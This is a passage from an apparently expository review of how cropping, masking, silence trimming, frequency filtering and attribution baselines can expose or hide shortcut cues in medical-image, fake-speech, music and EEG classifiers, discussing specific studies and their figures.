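| With ink | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove ink | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

The device evidently did not crop out ink itself, since the ink affected its results. The study recommends keeping ink out of the photographs and does not present the crop as part of the product. An auditor who cropped the pictures first would therefore have found three false alarms where a clinic that marks its patients' skin would get 58. This closely resembles the hypothetical skin classifier described earlier, except that these researchers compared all three conditions and nobody drew the wrong conclusion.

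The crop also did more than remove the ink. If the ink were the only problem, the cropped pictures should have produced about as many false alarms as the unmarked ones, but they produced 3 instead of 17. The larger lesion or the missing skin around it may have helped. Someone who compared only the marked and cropped pictures would attribute 55 false alarms to the ink, but comparing the marked and unmarked pictures gives 41. A crossed design would add a fourth set, the unmarked pictures cropped in the same way, to check that the remaining 14 come from the crop.

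The AUC fell by less than 0.05 while specificity almost halved, because AUC depends only on whether melanomas score higher than moles. When every lesion in the test has ink beside it, the ink raises the scores of both, and the ranking stays largely intact. The ranking would probably get worse in a clinic that marks only some lesions, since a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma. An audit that reports only AUC on uniformly marked pictures could miss most of the harm.

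The researchers' heatmaps of uncropped pictures linked the ink to the false alarms, so the explanations helped in this case. The researchers suggest that the shortcut may have arisen because the training set contained more ink beside melanomas than beside moles, but they did not retrain the network to test this.

### Diagnosis without the lungs

Much of this work during the COVID-19 pandemic was on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to recent COVID-19 detectors and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The detectors looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers had assembled the training data, which they consider nearly ideal for teaching shortcuts. They also warn that testing on external data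 is not enough to rule shortcuts out.

Inverse masks give a more direct check, though the results need careful reading. *MultiCOVID* (Hardy-Werbin, Maiques and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built to distinguish COVID-19, heart failure, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, using 8,578 samples from a hospital group in Barcelona. Before settling on a design, the researchers trained one model on whole X-rays, one on the lungs alone and one on everything except the lungs. All three reached accuracies between 67 and 74 per cent. Attention maps showed that the models used areas both inside and outside the lungs.

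The accuracies are weak evidence that the lungs hardly mattered. Healthy people supplied 5,909 of the 8,578 samples, so on test data with the same mix, a model that always answered "healthy" would be right 69 per cent of the time. The area around the lungs also contains legitimate evidence, such as heart size, which matters for heart failure. Hardy-Werbin and colleagues recognise this, but were concerned about oxygen tubes and catheters, which show that staff already consider the patient ill.

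They therefore blanked out everything except the lungs in every X-ray before training the final models. The mask was part of the system they evaluated, so it did not hide from them any cue the system could use, and they report no clinical deployment. In the final comparison, the radiologists saw whole X-rays while the system saw masked ones, and both had blood test results. The COVID-19 X-rays dated from March to May 2020 and all the others from earlier years, so even with the mask, a change in equipment or technique between those periods could let the system separate the classes from the lungs alone.

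Sourget and colleagues made five versions of each X-ray in PadChest, a large Spanish collection: the full picture, the lungs only, everything but the lungs, and the last two again with a rectangle in place of the lungs' exact outline. They trained a network on each version and tested every network on all five. Networks trained and tested on the same version scored AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested without the rectangle containing the lungs still scored at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60, so the surroundings evidently held more information than those three facts.

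More surprisingly, networks trained on full pictures, as developers would normally train them, did better on pictures without lungs than on pictures with only the lungs. This was true for all five conditions in the study. On the lungs alone, their scores for effusion, pneumonia and collapsed lung were near or below chance. Networks trained only on the lungs did well, so the lungs do contain useful information, but the full-picture networks apparently learned to depend on something else as well.

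Some of that dependence may be reasonable. An exact lung mask removes fluid just outside the lung, and it removes the heart, which a doctor needs to see to diagnose an enlarged heart. A network may also perform badly on mostly black pictures simply because its training data had none. Sourget and colleagues tested how much context the networks needed by gradually widening the masks. When only the area inside the mask was visible, performance approached the full-picture level only at a dilation factor of 50, which suggests that the networks used details close to the lungs. In the opposite test, where that area was hidden, the largest drop for most conditions came at a factor of 100 or more, when little of the picture remained. For pneumonia, performance stayed above chance until the mask covered everything. This is harder to explain by fluid or heart size, and Sourget and colleagues interpret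 the combined results as evidence of misleading correlations in the data.

The same experiment on eye photographs gave a more reassuring result, with a complication. The networks had to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs from the Chákṣu dataset. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUCs below are for networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

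| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc removed, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc removed, rectangle | 0.44 |

Networks given images without the disc performed close to chance, as expected if the disc is what matters. But networks scored 0.14 higher with the exact outline than with the rectangle, whether the disc was present or absent. One possible reason is that the outline combines drawings by the same five experts who decided which eyes had glaucoma, so it may carry some of their judgement about the disc's shape into the picture. A clinic would not have those drawings. The dataset is small and the difference may have other causes, but an audit that relied on the 0.78 could overestimate what the network learned from the photograph itself.

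Sourget and colleagues used masks to examine the networks, and they also reported results on the full images. None of the masks were part of a deployed system.

### Training on the crop

If cropping removes shortcuts, a natural remedy is to crop the training images and every image the model is given later. Harkness and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 detection. They trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals, then tested them on unseen patients from the same national database, on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds and on 852 from Granada in Spain.

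GradCAM, a coarse heatmap method, mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart in images that the best model correctly classified as COVID-19. Both areas seem medically sensible. A finer, gradient-based method also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations in the same images. An auditor who saw only the coarse maps could have approved the model more readily.

The researchers then retrained the three best designs on X-rays cropped to the rectangle around the lungs. The cropped versions did marginally worse on British patients, with the best design reaching an AUC of 0.77 in Leeds instead of 0.78. Harkness and colleagues checked the crops, found the lungs intact and proposed that the models could no longer use annotations in the margins. This is plausible, but a difference this small could also come from losing useful anatomy outside the rectangle or from the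 change in magnification. Erasing only the annotations from the full images would separate these explanations.

Two of the three designs improved slightly on the Spanish X-rays after training on cropped images. The Spanish collection's creators had already cropped its images, so cropping the training images made the two sets more alike. The improvement may therefore reflect matching preprocessing as much as better diagnosis from dropping a local shortcut.

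The crop left several suspicious cues in view. Support devices and general signs of health such as bone density were still visible, and heatmaps of the cropped model highlighted them. The direction of the X-ray also remained a cue, because it changes how large the heart appears and cropping to the lungs cannot undo that. Staff usually take chest X-rays from back to front, but take them from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand in position. In the training data, 83 per cent of COVID-19 pictures were front-to-back, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Those shares imply that about 47 per cent of front-to-back pictures showed a COVID-19 patient, compared with 25 per cent of back-to-front ones. The cropped version of the best model raised more false alarms on front-to-back pictures than the full version did. Removing some cues may have made it rely more on those that remained.

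Harkness and colleagues reach conflicting conclusions about whether cropping helps models separate COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They first suggest that it may, because the cropped models' AUC fell further when both were counted as positive. They later conclude the opposite, because the best model's error rate in patients with known pneumonia outcomes was 0.51 for the cropped version and 0.40 for the full version. The error rates are the more direct measure, and they suggest that cropping did not make the model better at telling the diseases apart. Differences between the sexes and between ethnic groups also persisted after cropping.

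All of this work was retrospective. The cropped-image models were both trained and tested on cropped images, so cropping was part of those versions of the system, and the full-image models were still available for comparison.

Cropping looks much less harmful in ultrasound. In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025) collected 17,119 images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Four trainee gynaecologists drew a rectangle around each tumour and marked text and other artefacts inside it for removal. The researchers trained their models on the cropped images and tested each model on a centre that had supplied none of its training data. The same models performed only marginally worse on uncropped images. Rectangles drawn by an automatic detector worked as well as the trainees'.

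This is good evidence that a future clinic could skip the manual crop without losing much accuracy. It is weaker evidence that ultrasound images contain no shortcuts. A model trained on crops could not have learned that some text in the margin is associated with cancer, so it would not use that text when the margin was restored. Training a second model on uncropped images could reveal such a shortcut. An average can also hide changes in individual predictions if some improve and others get worse.

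Calipers, the marks an examiner places on the screen to measure a tumour, need a separate check because the trainees did not mark them for removal. They could appear in both the cropped and uncropped images, so comparing the two reveals little about whether the model relies on them. Christiansen and colleagues show heatmaps for a few uncropped images in which the model attends to the tumour and not to text or calipers. This is encouraging, but a few examples are not enough to rule out a shortcut. The system was not in clinical use, and the researchers simulated its role in deciding which patients to refer to an expert.

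### Cues without a location

Cropping can remove a cue confined to one part of a picture, such as a tag or an ink mark, but some cues affect the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check a dataset for specific cues of this kind. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differences in sharpness and contrast separated the positive pictures from the negative ones. Three other collections, all assembled by medical professionals, showed no such difference. If sick patients' pictures are slightly blurrier than healthy patients' pictures, the lungs in them are blurrier too, so cropping to the lungs does not remove the cue.

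A simple calculation shows how little a crop may achieve. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are brighter than another's by c grey levels, while individual pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of s. The average over n pixels has a standard deviation of s/√n, so the two hospitals' averages differ by

c√n / s

standard deviations. With c = 1 and s = 50, a single pixel reveals almost nothing. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 50,176, which gives a separation of about 4.5. If each hospital supplies half the pictures, a cut-off midway between the averages then identifies the hospital 98.7 per cent of the time. Keeping only a quarter of the pixels halves the separation to 2.2, and the cut-off is still right 87 per cent of the time. Pixels in real X-rays don't vary independently, so a model would need a larger difference in brightness. But the crop still only reduces the number of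 places where the model can read the cue.

Heatmaps have trouble showing diffuse cues for much the same reason. If a hospital tag of 20 by 20 pixels adds 0.4 to a score, an attribution method that divides the credit evenly gives each of its pixels 0.001. If overall brightness adds the same 0.4, each pixel in the picture receives 0.000008. The tag stands out, while the brightness appears as a faint haze that disappears when researchers display only the highest scores. Covering one small square at a time doesn't help much, since the rest of the picture still shows the cue. Even a strong highlight is ambiguous, because it shows where the cue is but not what it is. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the model has detected pneumonia, or that it is detecting sharpness, which is easiest to measure where there is fine texture.

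Race is the most studied example. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for Black patients, although clinical experts cannot easily do this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55 and the distribution of diseases at most 0.61, so neither of these obvious explanations accounted for the result. The networks could still predict race after the images were cropped, had noise added, or were filtered to remove fine detail or coarse structure, and the researchers concluded that the ability involves every region of the image. They also froze a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This probe reached an AUC of 0.86.

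A high probe score shows that the information is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it for diagnosis. This limits what the crop experiment by Sutariya and Petersen can show. They trained disease classifiers on one American collection of X-rays, then tested them on that collection and a second one. They compared unaltered images with images processed by lung masking, lung cropping or CLAHE, a method that evens out contrast tile by tile. The race columns give the AUC of a probe on each frozen classifier.

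| Preprocessing | Race, same collection | Race, other collection | Diagnosis, same collection | Diagnosis, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On the other collection, cropping lowered race prediction from 0.623 to 0.593 and diagnostic AUC by only 0.004. Masking lowered race prediction further, but it also lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.046. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that a plain crop can reduce the encoding of race without sacrificing accuracy.

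The evidence supports a more modest version of that claim. Race prediction on the original collection did not fall after cropping, so the classifier still encoded about as much about race as before. Since the second collection was used only for testing, the probe must have learned from the original one. Its lower score on the second collection may mean that the racial signal transferred less well between hospitals, not that cropping removed it. The effect on fairness was also small. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on the second collection but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on the original. With masking, the gap on the second collection was 0.079, despite the lowest race score in the table. Still, cropping did no visible harm. Sutariya and Petersen applied each method in both training and testing and had no deployed system, so their experiment is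 about changing a classifier, not concealing how one works.

Viviano and colleagues trained models on masked X-rays and tested them on whole ones. In one experiment, they selected the data so that 90 per cent of the sick patients' training X-rays were taken from one direction, then reversed the link between direction and pneumonia in the test data. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.20, far below chance, because it had learned to rely on the direction and so tended to rank healthy patients above sick ones. Shuffling the pixels outside the marked areas of disease during training raised the AUC to 0.56, though results varied widely between runs. When the data contained no such link, the same training reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, no better than chance.

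The heatmaps did not improve along with the networks' performance. The most successful method in the linked experiment penalised the network whenever its activations differed between the masked and unmasked versions of a picture. It raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap between its heatmaps and the diseased areas fell from 0.05 to 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. In a second experiment, which linked an enlarged heart to the hospital that took the picture, masking the edges in training raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.77, but the heatmaps put more weight on the shoulder. Viviano and colleagues suggest that such failures may not always come from a particular part of the image. Their samples were small and the artificial links extreme, so the result may not hold for weaker links. Still, an auditor who judged these networks by whether the heatmap fell on the lungs would have ranked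 some of them wrongly.

Changing a property across the whole picture is a better test for a diffuse cue. Petrie and colleagues did this with their cropped skin photographs by lowering the red in every pixel, which shifts the picture towards blue. One of their networks had to decide whether a lesion needed a biopsy. With its cut-off set to catch 89 per cent of the lesions that needed one, it correctly cleared 97 per cent of the rest in normal pictures and 68 per cent after the largest shift. A network can therefore remain very sensitive to the camera and the lighting even after careful cropping has removed as many disks and rulers as possible. The result doesn't prove that the network had learned colour as a shortcut, since colour is also real evidence about a lesion.

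## Trimming and filtering sound and other signals

Researchers who work with sound or brain signals routinely clean their recordings. They cut the silence from the ends of speech and filter out frequencies they regard as noise. Classifiers have relied heavily on both silence and the lowest frequencies, which seem safe to remove because silence contains no words and listeners can't hear frequencies that low.

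### The silence around genuine speech

The best-documented case concerns detectors of fake speech, which researchers often train and test on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and fake recordings. Some of the fakes were made by text-to-speech programs and others by voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine recordings have much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Their explanation is that developers usually trim the recordings used to train text-to-speech programs, so the programs' output has little silence at either end.

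The usual measure of a detector is its equal error rate. A detector gives each recording a score, and a stricter cut-off rejects more genuine recordings but accepts fewer fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where these two shares are equal: the share of genuine recordings rejected and the share of fakes accepted. A perfect detector has a rate of zero, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Müller and colleagues trained a small network whose only input was the length of the opening silence, and its equal error rate was 15.1 per cent.

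To test whether full detectors also used the silence, they trimmed it with a common audio library. The software divides a recording into short frames, measures the energy of each and finds the loudest. It then discards frames from both ends until it reaches one that is within a set limit of the loudest. Here the limit was 40 decibels, so the frame needed at least one ten-thousandth of the loudest frame's energy. Pauses between words are kept. A smaller limit can trim more, because a frame has to be louder to be kept.

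One network trained on the original recordings had an error rate of 7.4 per cent on untrimmed test recordings and 35.3 per cent on trimmed ones. Three networks with error rates of 6 to 8 per cent on the original recordings still had rates of 26 to 27 per cent when the researchers trimmed the training recordings as well as the test recordings. One of these retrained networks had an error rate under 1 per cent on fakes from the programs it had trained on, but did much worse on fakes from new programs. Networks trained on untrimmed recordings had therefore apparently relied heavily on the silence to recognise unfamiliar fakes.

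The equal error rate can understate the harm to a detector already in use, because it is calculated with a new cut-off for each test set. If trimming made every recording look more fake by the same amount, the equal error rate would not change, but a detector with a fixed cut-off would start rejecting genuine speakers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report a similar effect in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*. With the cut-off fixed at zero, a detector trained on ordinary recordings tended to reject genuine speech after they removed the silence from it.

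### Length and content

Zhang and colleagues separated the amount of silence in a recording from the sound of that silence, both of which trimming removes. Silence makes up about 40 per cent of a typical genuine recording in ASVspoof. Scoring recordings by that share alone identified the text-to-speech fakes in the test set with error rates between 0.2 and 7.9 per cent, depending on the program that made them. For voice conversion the error rates were 46 to 47 per cent, close to guessing, because a converted recording keeps the pauses of the original.

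The content of the silence helps detect those fakes. Real silence contains breaths, lip movements and faint background noise, which many conversion programs alter. Müller and colleagues consider these alterations legitimate evidence of a fake, but they object to detectors relying on the uneven lengths of the silences. Trimming removes both the legitimate evidence and the length shortcut, so the rise in error after trimming doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

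Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors under several treatments. Their cutting also removed pauses in the middle of a recording, unlike the trimming above. The table gives equal error rates on the test set, as percentages.

| Treatment | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recordings | 1.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Speech masked, silence kept | 6.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| Silence muted, its length kept | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
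| Silence cut from test recordings only | 25.5 | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| Silence cut from training and test recordings | 20.1 | 26.4 | 21.0 |

All three detectors did better with only the silence than with only the speech. Muting the silent stretches raised SENet's error by only about 2 points, because the stretches kept their length. An auditor who only muted them could wrongly conclude that silence hardly mattered.

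The settings of the cutting software also matter. It detected silence in windows of 10, 20 or 30 milliseconds, and longer windows left more silence behind. When SENet was retrained for each setting, its error was 20.1 per cent with 10-millisecond windows, 14.1 per cent with 20 and 8.7 per cent with 30. Two laboratories could therefore both report that they had "removed silence" and get error rates more than 11 percentage points apart.

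Heatmaps revealed the cue when it was present. For a text-to-speech fake, the heatmap of the SENet trained on whole recordings mainly highlighted the opening, where a genuine recording would have had silence. The heatmap of the SENet trained without silence mostly highlighted speech below 1,000 hertz, along with any pauses the cutting had missed. But these are different models, and Zhang and colleagues show only one recording of each kind. They don't show the first model's heatmap for a recording with its silence cut out, which is what an auditor who trimmed first would see.

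In these studies, trimming was a declared part of the experiment, and it exposed the shortcut. It would hide the shortcut if auditors tested the detector on trimmed audio but the deployed detector received untrimmed audio. The opposite mismatch, with testing on untrimmed audio and deployment on trimmed audio, may be more common because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many speech systems remove silence first. SENet's error rate was 1.1 per cent on the benchmark but could be closer to 25.5 per cent if it were installed behind such a system.

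### Which layer holds the evidence

Many researchers study fake speech by training a small classifier on the activations at each layer of a large speech model, then ranking the layers by how well the classifier does. The ranking is supposed to show which layers contain evidence of fakery. If the recordings contain a silence shortcut, the ranking may partly show which layers best let a classifier exploit silence.

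Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested this on WavLM Base, a speech model with 12 main layers. They summarised each layer's activations by their mean over time, or by their mean and standard deviation, and trained a small classifier on each summary, which gave 24 set-ups. They trained each set-up on recordings with silence and on recordings without it, tested each version on both, and repeated the training five times. Training never changed WavLM itself, so any difference between results had to come from the layer, the recordings or the classifier.

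The silence cue was large. The median opening silence in the test set was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. These are the equal error rates for layer 4, with the standard deviation included:

| | Tested with silence | Tested on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained on trimmed recordings | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming only the test recordings raised the error of the classifier trained with silence by 6.3 points and that of the classifier trained without it by 0.6, so general damage to the recordings can't explain most of the larger increase. Across the 24 set-ups, the increase was 6.3 to 19.9 points for classifiers trained with silence and 0.1 to 4.1 for those trained without it. An auditor who trimmed every recording before starting would find no effect of the outer silence at any layer.

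The loss also varied between fakes. Error rose most for those from a program built on Tacotron 2, by 17 to 24 points in the set-ups that Elabid and Arar examined. Zhang and colleagues had also found severe losses for this program, and they attribute them to the missing silence at the start and end of its output.

The next table compares the layers when training and test recordings match, again with the standard deviation included. Rank 1 is best.

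| Layer | Error with silence | Rank | Error after trimming | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15% | 6 | 15.97% | 12 |
| 2 | 2.78% | 5 | 11.90% | 10 |
| 3 | 1.61% | 3 | 8.67% | 5 |
| 4 | 1.48% | 2 | 5.99% | 3 |
| 5 | 1.37% | 1 | 5.03% | 1 |
| 6 | 2.37% | 4 | 5.26% | 2 |
| 7–12 | 3.23–5.89% | 7–12 | 6.72–11.94% | 4, 6–9, 11 |

Elabid and Arar compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The 12 layers form 66 pairs, of which 52 kept their order and 14 swapped, so tau is (52 − 14) / 66, or 0.58. In 11 of the 14 swaps, layer 1 or layer 2 dropped below a deeper layer.

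The middle layers are the most useful with or without silence in the recordings, but conclusions about the first two layers depend on it. Layer 1 looks better than every layer in the second half of the model when the silence is left in, and is the worst layer of all after trimming. Trimming can also change which layer a researcher picks, even when the best layer stays the same. Researchers normally pick a layer using separate development recordings, and here they would have picked layer 3 with silence and layer 5 without.

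Elabid and Arar also trained probes to estimate the length of the opening silence, and these did about equally well at every layer, so it would be wrong to conclude that WavLM stores silence specifically in its early layers. The early layers may instead have offered a classifier less evidence of other kinds, leaving it less to use in place of silence. The ranking shows only where a small classifier can extract something useful, and nobody had trained WavLM to detect fakes, so even "stores evidence of fakery" is a loose description.

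The shortcut was also specific to the benchmark. On In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures, the fakes have the longer opening silence. Trimming the test recordings changed the error of classifiers trained on untrimmed recordings by at most 1.1 points. An audit that used only In-the-Wild could therefore miss a classifier's heavy dependence on silence elsewhere. Trimming the training recordings as well lowered the error in most set-ups, with a statistically clear improvement for layers 5 to 9.

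### Too little trimming or too much

The 40-decibel rule leaves some of the cue behind. If a click comes before a pause, the software stops trimming at the click and keeps the pause. A simple classifier given only measurements of the remaining silence had an error rate of about 33 to 36 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Elabid and Arar therefore repeated the work at 20 and 15 decibels. Tau fell to between 0.36 and 0.48 on the ASVspoof test set. Layer 6 became the best layer at 15 decibels, and at 20 decibels it either led or practically tied with layer 5. The strictest setting may not be the cleanest test, because it may also remove speech. At 15 decibels, anything at the edges with less than about a thirtieth of the loudest frame's energy is discarded, and a soft "f" or "th" can easily be that faint beside a loud vowel. This rule cut a median of 54 per cent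 from the genuine recordings, and the material it removed beyond the 40-decibel cut began where the 40-decibel rule had detected sound.

Nobody inspected what the stricter thresholds removed, so it is unclear why the best layer changed. They might have removed the remaining silence or started to cut into the speech. Elabid and Arar added these thresholds after seeing the main results and present them as a sensitivity check, which seems right. The 40-decibel result is safer to quote, provided it isn't described as a test with all the silence removed.

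### What padding does to the rest of the recording

Trimmed recordings differ in length, but many systems need inputs of a fixed length, so they pad shorter recordings with zeros. This puts silence back at the end of the recording. The padding also changes how WavLM Base represents the speech.

The cause is a normalisation step in the first layer of the model's front end. For each channel, the step subtracts the average over the whole input and divides by the standard deviation, and the padding counts towards both. Suppose a channel has an average of zero and a variance of v during the real recording, and that zeros fill a share p of the padded input. The variance over the whole input is then (1 − p)v, so the step multiplies the real values by

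1 / √(1 − p)

relative to the unpadded recording. In a random sample of 500 files, trimmed recordings needed a median of 1.76 seconds of padding to fill a four-second window. That makes p equal to 0.44 and inflates the real values by 34 per cent. Untrimmed recordings needed 0.85 seconds, which inflates them by 13 per cent.

Real channels are less regular, but Elabid and Arar measured changes of similar size. At layer 4, padding changed the features by an average of 31 per cent of their size for untrimmed recordings and 44 per cent for trimmed ones. An attention mask, which tells later layers to ignore the padding, reduced these changes to 15 and 34 per cent, but could not remove them completely because it acts after the normalisation.

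A trimming experiment with padding thus changes both the silence and the representation of everything else. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing each recording at its own length. The problem is hard to detect from accuracy. For layer 4, error on untrimmed recordings from the ASVspoof test set was 1.23 per cent with padding and 1.48 per cent without it. On trimmed recordings, it was 6.42 per cent with padding and 6.44 per cent without it. Padding is a greater concern when comparing the activations themselves. The finding applies to this model, and others may normalise their inputs differently.

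### Music below the range of hearing

An auditor could at least notice silence by listening. In *Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) found music classifiers that used sound nobody can hear. The classifiers sorted 30-second recordings from the GTZAN benchmark into ten genres and were among the best reported for it. Their inputs came from a bank of 85 filters covering different frequencies, 12 of which were centred below 20 hertz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing.

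The researchers filtered out most of the energy below 20 hertz in the test recordings and checked that they could hear no difference. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2 to 31.6 per cent. Versions with more elaborate features lost 19 to 37 percentage points.

Those drops may overstate the reliance on inaudible sound, because the classifiers had never trained on filtered recordings and filtering pushed some of their inputs far outside the usual range. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained a simple decision tree on only the features below 20 hertz, and it was right 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When they removed duplicate and distorted recordings and kept each artist's work entirely in either the training or the test set, the tree's accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent. Much of the inaudible information had evidently helped it recognise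 particular recordings or artists rather than genres, perhaps through traces of how the music was recorded.

The filter exposed the cue here because the researchers compared results with and without filtering. If they had applied the same filter only during the audit, as routine cleaning, it would have hidden the cue. Playing the important passages aloud would not have revealed the cue either. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues suggest removing these frequencies before training where they are irrelevant, which would change the system itself.

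### Slow drift in brain recordings

Filtering led to a longer dispute over electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object and trained a network to tell from the EEG which kind a person was looking at. The network was right 82.9 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. But each person saw the 50 pictures of each kind in a single 25-second block, and the training and test data came from the same blocks. EEG signals drift slowly for reasons unrelated to what someone sees, so a network could get the right answer by recognising the block.

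Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020) that this had happened. The original paper reported a filter that kept only frequencies between 14 and 71 hertz, which would have removed slow drift. Li and colleagues applied that filter to their own block-by-block recordings and could not reproduce the high accuracy. They then learned by email that the original team had not run the filter, and without it they could reproduce the result. An auditor who followed the published description would therefore have removed the slow drift, a cue that was still in the data the original team used.

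Filtering slow activity out of the original data reduced accuracy from about 93 per cent (obtained with the released code, and higher than the published figure) to about 32. An early version of the study, *Training on the test set?* (2018), reports that a network given a single millisecond of the unfiltered signal was right 92.9 per cent of the time. A response to a picture takes much longer than a millisecond to unfold, but a slow drift is visible at any instant.

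The remaining 32 per cent could still be a block effect. Accuracy on the original data dropped to chance when the test pictures came from blocks that the network had not trained on. Each person saw each kind of object in only one block, so this test also required the network to work on new people, which is harder. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by recording one person several times. With filtered data, accuracy across separate runs was at chance. Without filtering, accuracy fell across runs that used the same order of objects, and fell to chance when the order changed. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) explains that repeating the same order is not enough, because each kind of object still appears at the same time after the start of the experiment.

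Members of the original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020), accepting that drift inflated the original figure. With properly filtered data, their best network was right 48.8 per cent of the time using only frequencies from 55 to 95 hertz, which they regard as real information about the pictures. They also tested their networks on signals recorded during the ten-second blank screens between blocks. If drift drove the predictions, the networks should have labelled a blank screen as the kind of object shown just before or just after it. They did so 4 to 9 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for guessing. Palazzo and colleagues attribute Li and colleagues' results to long sessions without breaks, which they think left the viewer inattentive and the signal dominated by drift.

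The blank-screen check is reasonable evidence against a simple drift, though a network trained on responses to pictures might not work on blank-screen recordings. The filter is weaker evidence than Palazzo and colleagues suggest when they argue that rhythms this fast are unlikely to carry a slow drift. The strength of a fast rhythm can change slowly, for instance as a muscle tenses, and a filter that keeps the rhythm also keeps that change. Palazzo and colleagues' training and test data also still came from the same blocks. When they showed the kinds of object in random order, their networks performed at chance, as Li and colleagues' had. They attribute this to the rapid mixing suppressing the brain's response. An experiment would address both sides' objections if it showed each kind of object in several short blocks, in a different order each time and with breaks, and tested on whole blocks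 left out of training.

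## Reference inputs, feature encodings and groupings inside explanation methods

Cropping, trimming and filtering remove a cue before the model receives it. But a cue can also reach the model intact and change its output, yet receive no attribution, because explanation methods include their own preprocessing. They compare the input with a reference, use the feature columns that data engineers chose, or score groups of pixels instead of single ones. In most of these cases, removing the cue would still change the output, but the explanation would give an auditor no reason to test this.

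### Comparing the input with a reference

Integrated gradients is a popular attribution method for neural networks. It builds on the gradient, which for a pixel is the rate at which the model's output changes as the pixel gets brighter. The gradient at the input itself can mislead, because a confident network's output often levels off, and small changes to an important pixel then make almost no difference. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a reference input, often a plain black picture, turns it gradually into the real input and averages the gradient along the way. The score of pixel i is

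score_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα

Here f is the model, x is the input, r is the reference, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), so the method divides up the difference between the two outputs rather than f(x) itself.

The factor (x_i − r_i) can hide a cue. Take a model with a single pixel and the output f = 1 − brightness, where black is 0 and white is 1. The gradient is −1 everywhere. A black mark gets an output of 1, the highest possible, but its score depends on the reference:

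| Reference | Input − reference | Average gradient | Score of the black mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |

This model responds only to darkness, yet the darkest possible mark gets a score of zero when the reference is black. The score is calculated correctly, because the method divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference, and both outputs are 1.

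*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a less artificial example. A medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is zero and the reference is all zeros, the explanation method gives blood sugar no credit for a prediction of high risk, even though such a reading would be fatal. In images, any single-colour reference likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

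They also describe a network trained on handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network relied heavily on the patch, and integrated gradients revealed this when the researchers averaged the scores over many references drawn from the training pictures. A black reference could not have revealed it for the zeros, because their patch is already black.

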